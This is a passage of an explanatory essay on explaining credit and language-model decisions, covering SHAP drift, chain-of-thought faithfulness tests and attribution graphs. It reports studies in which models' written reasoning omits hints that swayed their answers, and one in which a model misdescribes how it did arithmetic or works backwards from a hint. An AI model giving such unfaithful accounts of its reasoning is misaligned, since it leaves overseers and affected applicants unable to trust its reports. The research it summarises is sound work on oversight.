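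But attributions can also fail to show a change that matters. Suppose that in a recession, half of the applicants in the invented credit model still have a missed payment and half still have high debt, but the same applicants now have both. Each input looks unchanged on its own, and with the original baseline, the average absolute SHAP value of each stays at 0.10, so their shares stay at 50% each. The average predicted risk, however, rises from 0.3 to 0.4, which anyone monitoring the predictions would notice.

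| What happens | Each input on its own | Predictions | Attribution shares | Errors, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shift on a feature the model ignores | Change | Same | Same | Usually the same |
| Missed payments and high debt start to occur together | Same | Change | Same | Same, if the model is right |
| A retrained model relies more on postcode but predicts a similar spread of risks | Same | Same | Change | May change |
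| People with the same inputs default more often | Same | Same | Same | Change |

Attribution drift is most useful for the case in the third row. Even there, a simple alternative is to run the old and new models on the same applicants and count how often their decisions differ. That would show how many people the retraining affects, and attributions could then suggest why. The case in the last row is the most serious for a lender, and only actual repayments can reveal it.

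Direct comparisons of these methods are scarce. The most relevant one is in the evaluation by Blattner and colleagues, who applied the credit models to data from a different period and compared lists of ten features that could account for the change in the models' predictions and accuracy. Some lists came from statistics on the inputs, including the population stability index. Others contained the features whose importance had changed most, measured either with SHAP or by shuffling one feature at a time and recording the loss of accuracy. They also included each tool's original top-ten list, drawn up without the new data.

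Some tools identified the sources of the change, but there was no evidence that lists recomputed on new data did better than the original ones. The shuffling method also requires data on who defaulted, so a lender could not use it during the year when an early warning would be most valuable.

This single study tested how well the methods diagnose a known change, not which would have raised an alarm first or how many false alarms each would have caused. A lender could test both on its own model by planting faults, as Adebayo and colleagues did with hospital tags. It could train a copy on data in which postcode falsely predicts default, run that copy on past applications, and record which monitors detect the fault and how soon. It would also need to run the same monitors on copies without the fault to measure how often they raise false alarms.

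## Whether the answer changes for large language models

A lender can plant a false link between postcode and default because its credit model takes a fixed list of named features. A large language model asked whether to approve a loan might instead be given text, such as the applicant's bank statements, a letter from her employer and her emails to the bank. Her postcode might appear in six places in these documents, or the name of a local school might reveal it. The American guidance on model risk does not cover large language models.

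### Why feature attribution fits badly

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. If the file has 20,000 tokens, exact SHAP values would require considering $2^{20{,}000}$ subsets of them, and 20,000 attributions would be too many for a person to read. The lender can group tokens into sentences or documents, but the explanation then depends on the grouping. Single words also change the meaning of the words around them. For example, removing "not" from "she has not missed a payment" makes the sentence say that she has missed one.

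It is also unclear what should replace a removed token. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the usual replacements, such as blank or random tokens, produce text unlike anything in the training data. The change in the output may then show only how the model reacts to strange input.

It is also harder to choose which output to explain. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and an attribution explains one of those scores. A 300-word refusal letter takes at least 300 such steps, many of which mainly affect grammar. The lender could choose to explain just the word "refuse", but by then the model's earlier sentences are part of its input. The attribution may point to the model's own statement that the applicant's debts are high, without showing where that statement came from.

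Most services also pick tokens partly at random, so the same file can lead to an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. An explanation of one run will not reveal this. Many lenders rent their language model from a developer that discloses neither the weights nor the training data, so the lenders cannot compute gradients or draw a baseline from that data.

### The model's stated reasoning

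Many language models generate a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. The model itself produces this text and the answer can depend on it, so it is not quite a post-hoc explanation. If the answer does depend on the text, a loan officer could read the reasons directly.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for a chain of thought to be faithful. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated steps instead of on something unstated, the steps must include every important cause, and they should follow sound rules of reasoning. Barez and colleagues do not require the text to report every internal calculation, citing Fleisher's argument that an idealised account can be enough.

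The most common test plants a hint:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. These rates are low even though both models were trained to reason at length, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that such models mention hints of this kind significantly more often than ordinary language models do.

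Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. He assessed the same transcripts twice, first using another model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, and then using a keyword search, with unclear cases sent to a panel of three models.

| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Difference in points |
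|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
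| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in this one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The scores depend just as much on how faithfulness is judged. Qwen3.5-27B looks almost perfectly faithful if any mention of the professor counts, but much less faithful if the reasoning must have relied on the professor.

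The rate of acknowledgement also varies greatly with the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgements in the reasoning for 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier choice. A note in a loan file that the bank refused the applicant last year is a hint of the second kind.

The applicant would probably see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning passages and 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the instructions asked the model to select one option, which didn't require listing its influences. Under either interpretation, someone who reads only the answer will usually miss those influences.

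Language models increasingly work with material they retrieve themselves. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained a clue to the user's views, sometimes in the user's own message and sometimes in the result of a tool, such as an email search. The researchers then checked whether the answer took the user's side and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. If answers follow the cue at a rate $c$, and the reasoning records the decision in a share $v$ of those answers, the rate of unrecorded influence is

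$$u = c\,(1 - v)$$

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records 60% of those decisions, 20% of all answers follow the cue with no record in the reasoning. On every model, $u$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. OLMo 3.1-32B, which did well in Young's test, recorded the decision 77 percentage points less often for cues from tools, although it also followed those cues less often. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap in $u$ on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence became more common for cues in the user's message.

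This limits how much a reviewer can learn by reading the reasoning. Gema and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.73 with the reasoning, at most 0.019 higher than without it. For cues from tools, the improvement could have been due to chance. The reasoning helped a weaker monitor slightly more.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a good objection to hint tests, which is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might prompt the model to consider an argument for option C, and the written argument might then produce the answer. But an applicant would still want to know about the hint if the model would not have written the argument without it.

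Another kind of test changes the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes too. Researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), insert errors. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the text to reach it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and that in other cases the model keeps writing long after its answer is settled. One explanation is that a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it generates the next token, so it has to rely on the text for a long calculation. A loan refusal may not need a long calculation, so the model could reach it without relying on the reasons it writes.

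Developers can train models to do better on these tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that gains on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to another. People already rely on models' stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and found that 217 treated the reasoning as an account of the model's computation and based their methods or safety claims on it. Among medical papers, the count was 14 of 35.

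### Tracing the internal computation

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for its reasons without asking it. One method, the *attribution graph*, works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate parts of the model with a large dictionary of *features*. These are patterns of internal activity, and only a few are active at once.
2. They read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "a number near 36".
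3. For one prompt, they put the features in place of the original parts. They hold some of the model's other calculations fixed, including which earlier tokens it draws on, and add an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, and draw the contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output.
5. They remove the weak arrows, then change some features in the original model to see whether its output responds as the graph predicts.

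Barez and colleagues describe two results that Lindsey and colleagues obtained with this kind of analysis. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using some features that calculate sums and others that work like a lookup table, for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. In the second, the model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps appeared to derive 4 from an intermediate value of 0.8, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to get 0.8.

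The share of a model's behaviour that a graph accounts for varies. The features carry most of the calculation for a prompt when the error terms are small, but a tidy graph can leave most of it out when they are large, so researchers need to report their size each time. Because the method fixes which tokens the model draws on, the graph does not explain why the model drew on them. The labels are people's interpretations, and the arrows that remain depend on where the researchers set the cut-off.

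The features may not be unique. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues of sparse autoencoders, which build such dictionaries in a closely related way. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different features, and random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature, so the last step is essential.

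An attribution graph is still a post-hoc explanation, since a separate method produces it after training. But unlike SHAP values, it describes the model's intermediate steps between input and output. The two invented credit models had identical SHAP values for an applicant with both a missed payment and high debt, though only one multiplied the two facts together. A good graph of a network that had learned the multiplication should include a feature that responds to the combination, and a validator could switch that feature off to check its effect. In Creel's terms, this is partial functional transparency for one input. It is not full transparency because the validator follows a simplified replacement for the model and needs a new graph for the next applicant.

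### Language models built to be interpretable

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs challenged the impression that Rudin's preference for interpretable models has little application to text. They did so with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that they trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

Before training, they used other language models to label the text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones. They then built a layer just before the model's output that divides its internal state into labelled concepts, concepts the model learned without labels, and a remainder. The score of any possible next token $y$ is the sum of three parts:

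$$s_y = a_y + b_y + r_y$$

The term $a_y$ comes from the labelled concepts, $b_y$ from the unlabelled ones and $r_y$ from the remainder. Both $a_y$ and $b_y$ can be divided into the contributions of single concepts. If the word "refuse" has a score of 8 and the concept "late payments" contributes 3, removing that contribution lowers the score to exactly 5. The refused borrower could not read her SHAP value of 0.15 this way.

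Madsen and colleagues recognise that an exact sum is easy to guarantee when one term is whatever the others leave over. They therefore trained the model to rely less on this remainder. In the final version, the concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions. But that figure includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one, so the share that a person could read from the labels is smaller.

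The labels can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but its label would leave out the information about gender. A lender could have the same problem with a concept called "stable employment" that also carried information about age. A language model rated the match between the labels and the words their concepts promote at 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5.

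Madsen and colleagues' guarantee covers only the last step of Steerling-8B, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A reader can check how the active concepts, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled for each token, add up to the output. She cannot see why those concepts are active, because a network with billions of parameters still determines that.

The design does solve one problem with feature attribution. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so it has a learned representation of a missing token, which serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. The limits that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for integrated gradients presumably still apply. The model can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, though similarity does not show that a passage caused the output.

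It is hard to isolate how much Steerling-8B's design reduces its performance. The model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of about the same size ranged from 48.2 to 67.3, with a mean of 57.8. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, which may explain some of the gap. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, while five comparable models ranged from 27.9 to 55.4, with a mean of 45.4. Madsen and colleagues call both versions "competitive", which is generous for the instruction-trained version.

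Their better evidence comes from smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that did not grow with scale. They also tried removing the remainder, to force every prediction through the concepts, but the model lost too much capability. They therefore kept the remainder, which leaves part of each prediction unexplained.

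No one has shown that the approach works for the largest models either. The biggest model Gema and colleagues tested has 1.6 trillion parameters, 200 times as many as Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to take up under 1% of a model that large, compared with 4% of theirs, but this is an extrapolation.

### Evidence for a release decision

A developer with such findings must decide how much they should count when it considers releasing a model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists minimum steps for developers to check before they go ahead. These include setting limits on acceptable risk, having people attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, and using controls such as independent audits and staged release. The list does not include explanation methods suited to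 large language models, which Barrett and colleagues name among the issues for future versions.

The research since then supports using these methods alongside behavioural tests, but not in place of them. Suppose a developer examines attribution graphs for 300 randomly chosen prompts and finds no sign that the model relies on planted hints. Even if every graph were accurate, the model could still rely on such hints in as many as 1% of prompts. A single graph that does show reliance on a hint is more useful, because the developer can plant similar hints in thousands of prompts and count how often the answer changes. If it changes often, the developer has a reason to delay the release, whatever reasoning the model gives.

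Barrett and colleagues also want developers to publish much of their risk documentation, such as in *system cards*, which describe a model and its tests. For interpretability findings, a useful card would state how many prompts the researchers examined, how much of the computation their method left unexplained, and which behavioural tests confirmed the result. A bank that rents the model cannot repeat the internal analysis, but it can run the behavioural tests on its own loan files.
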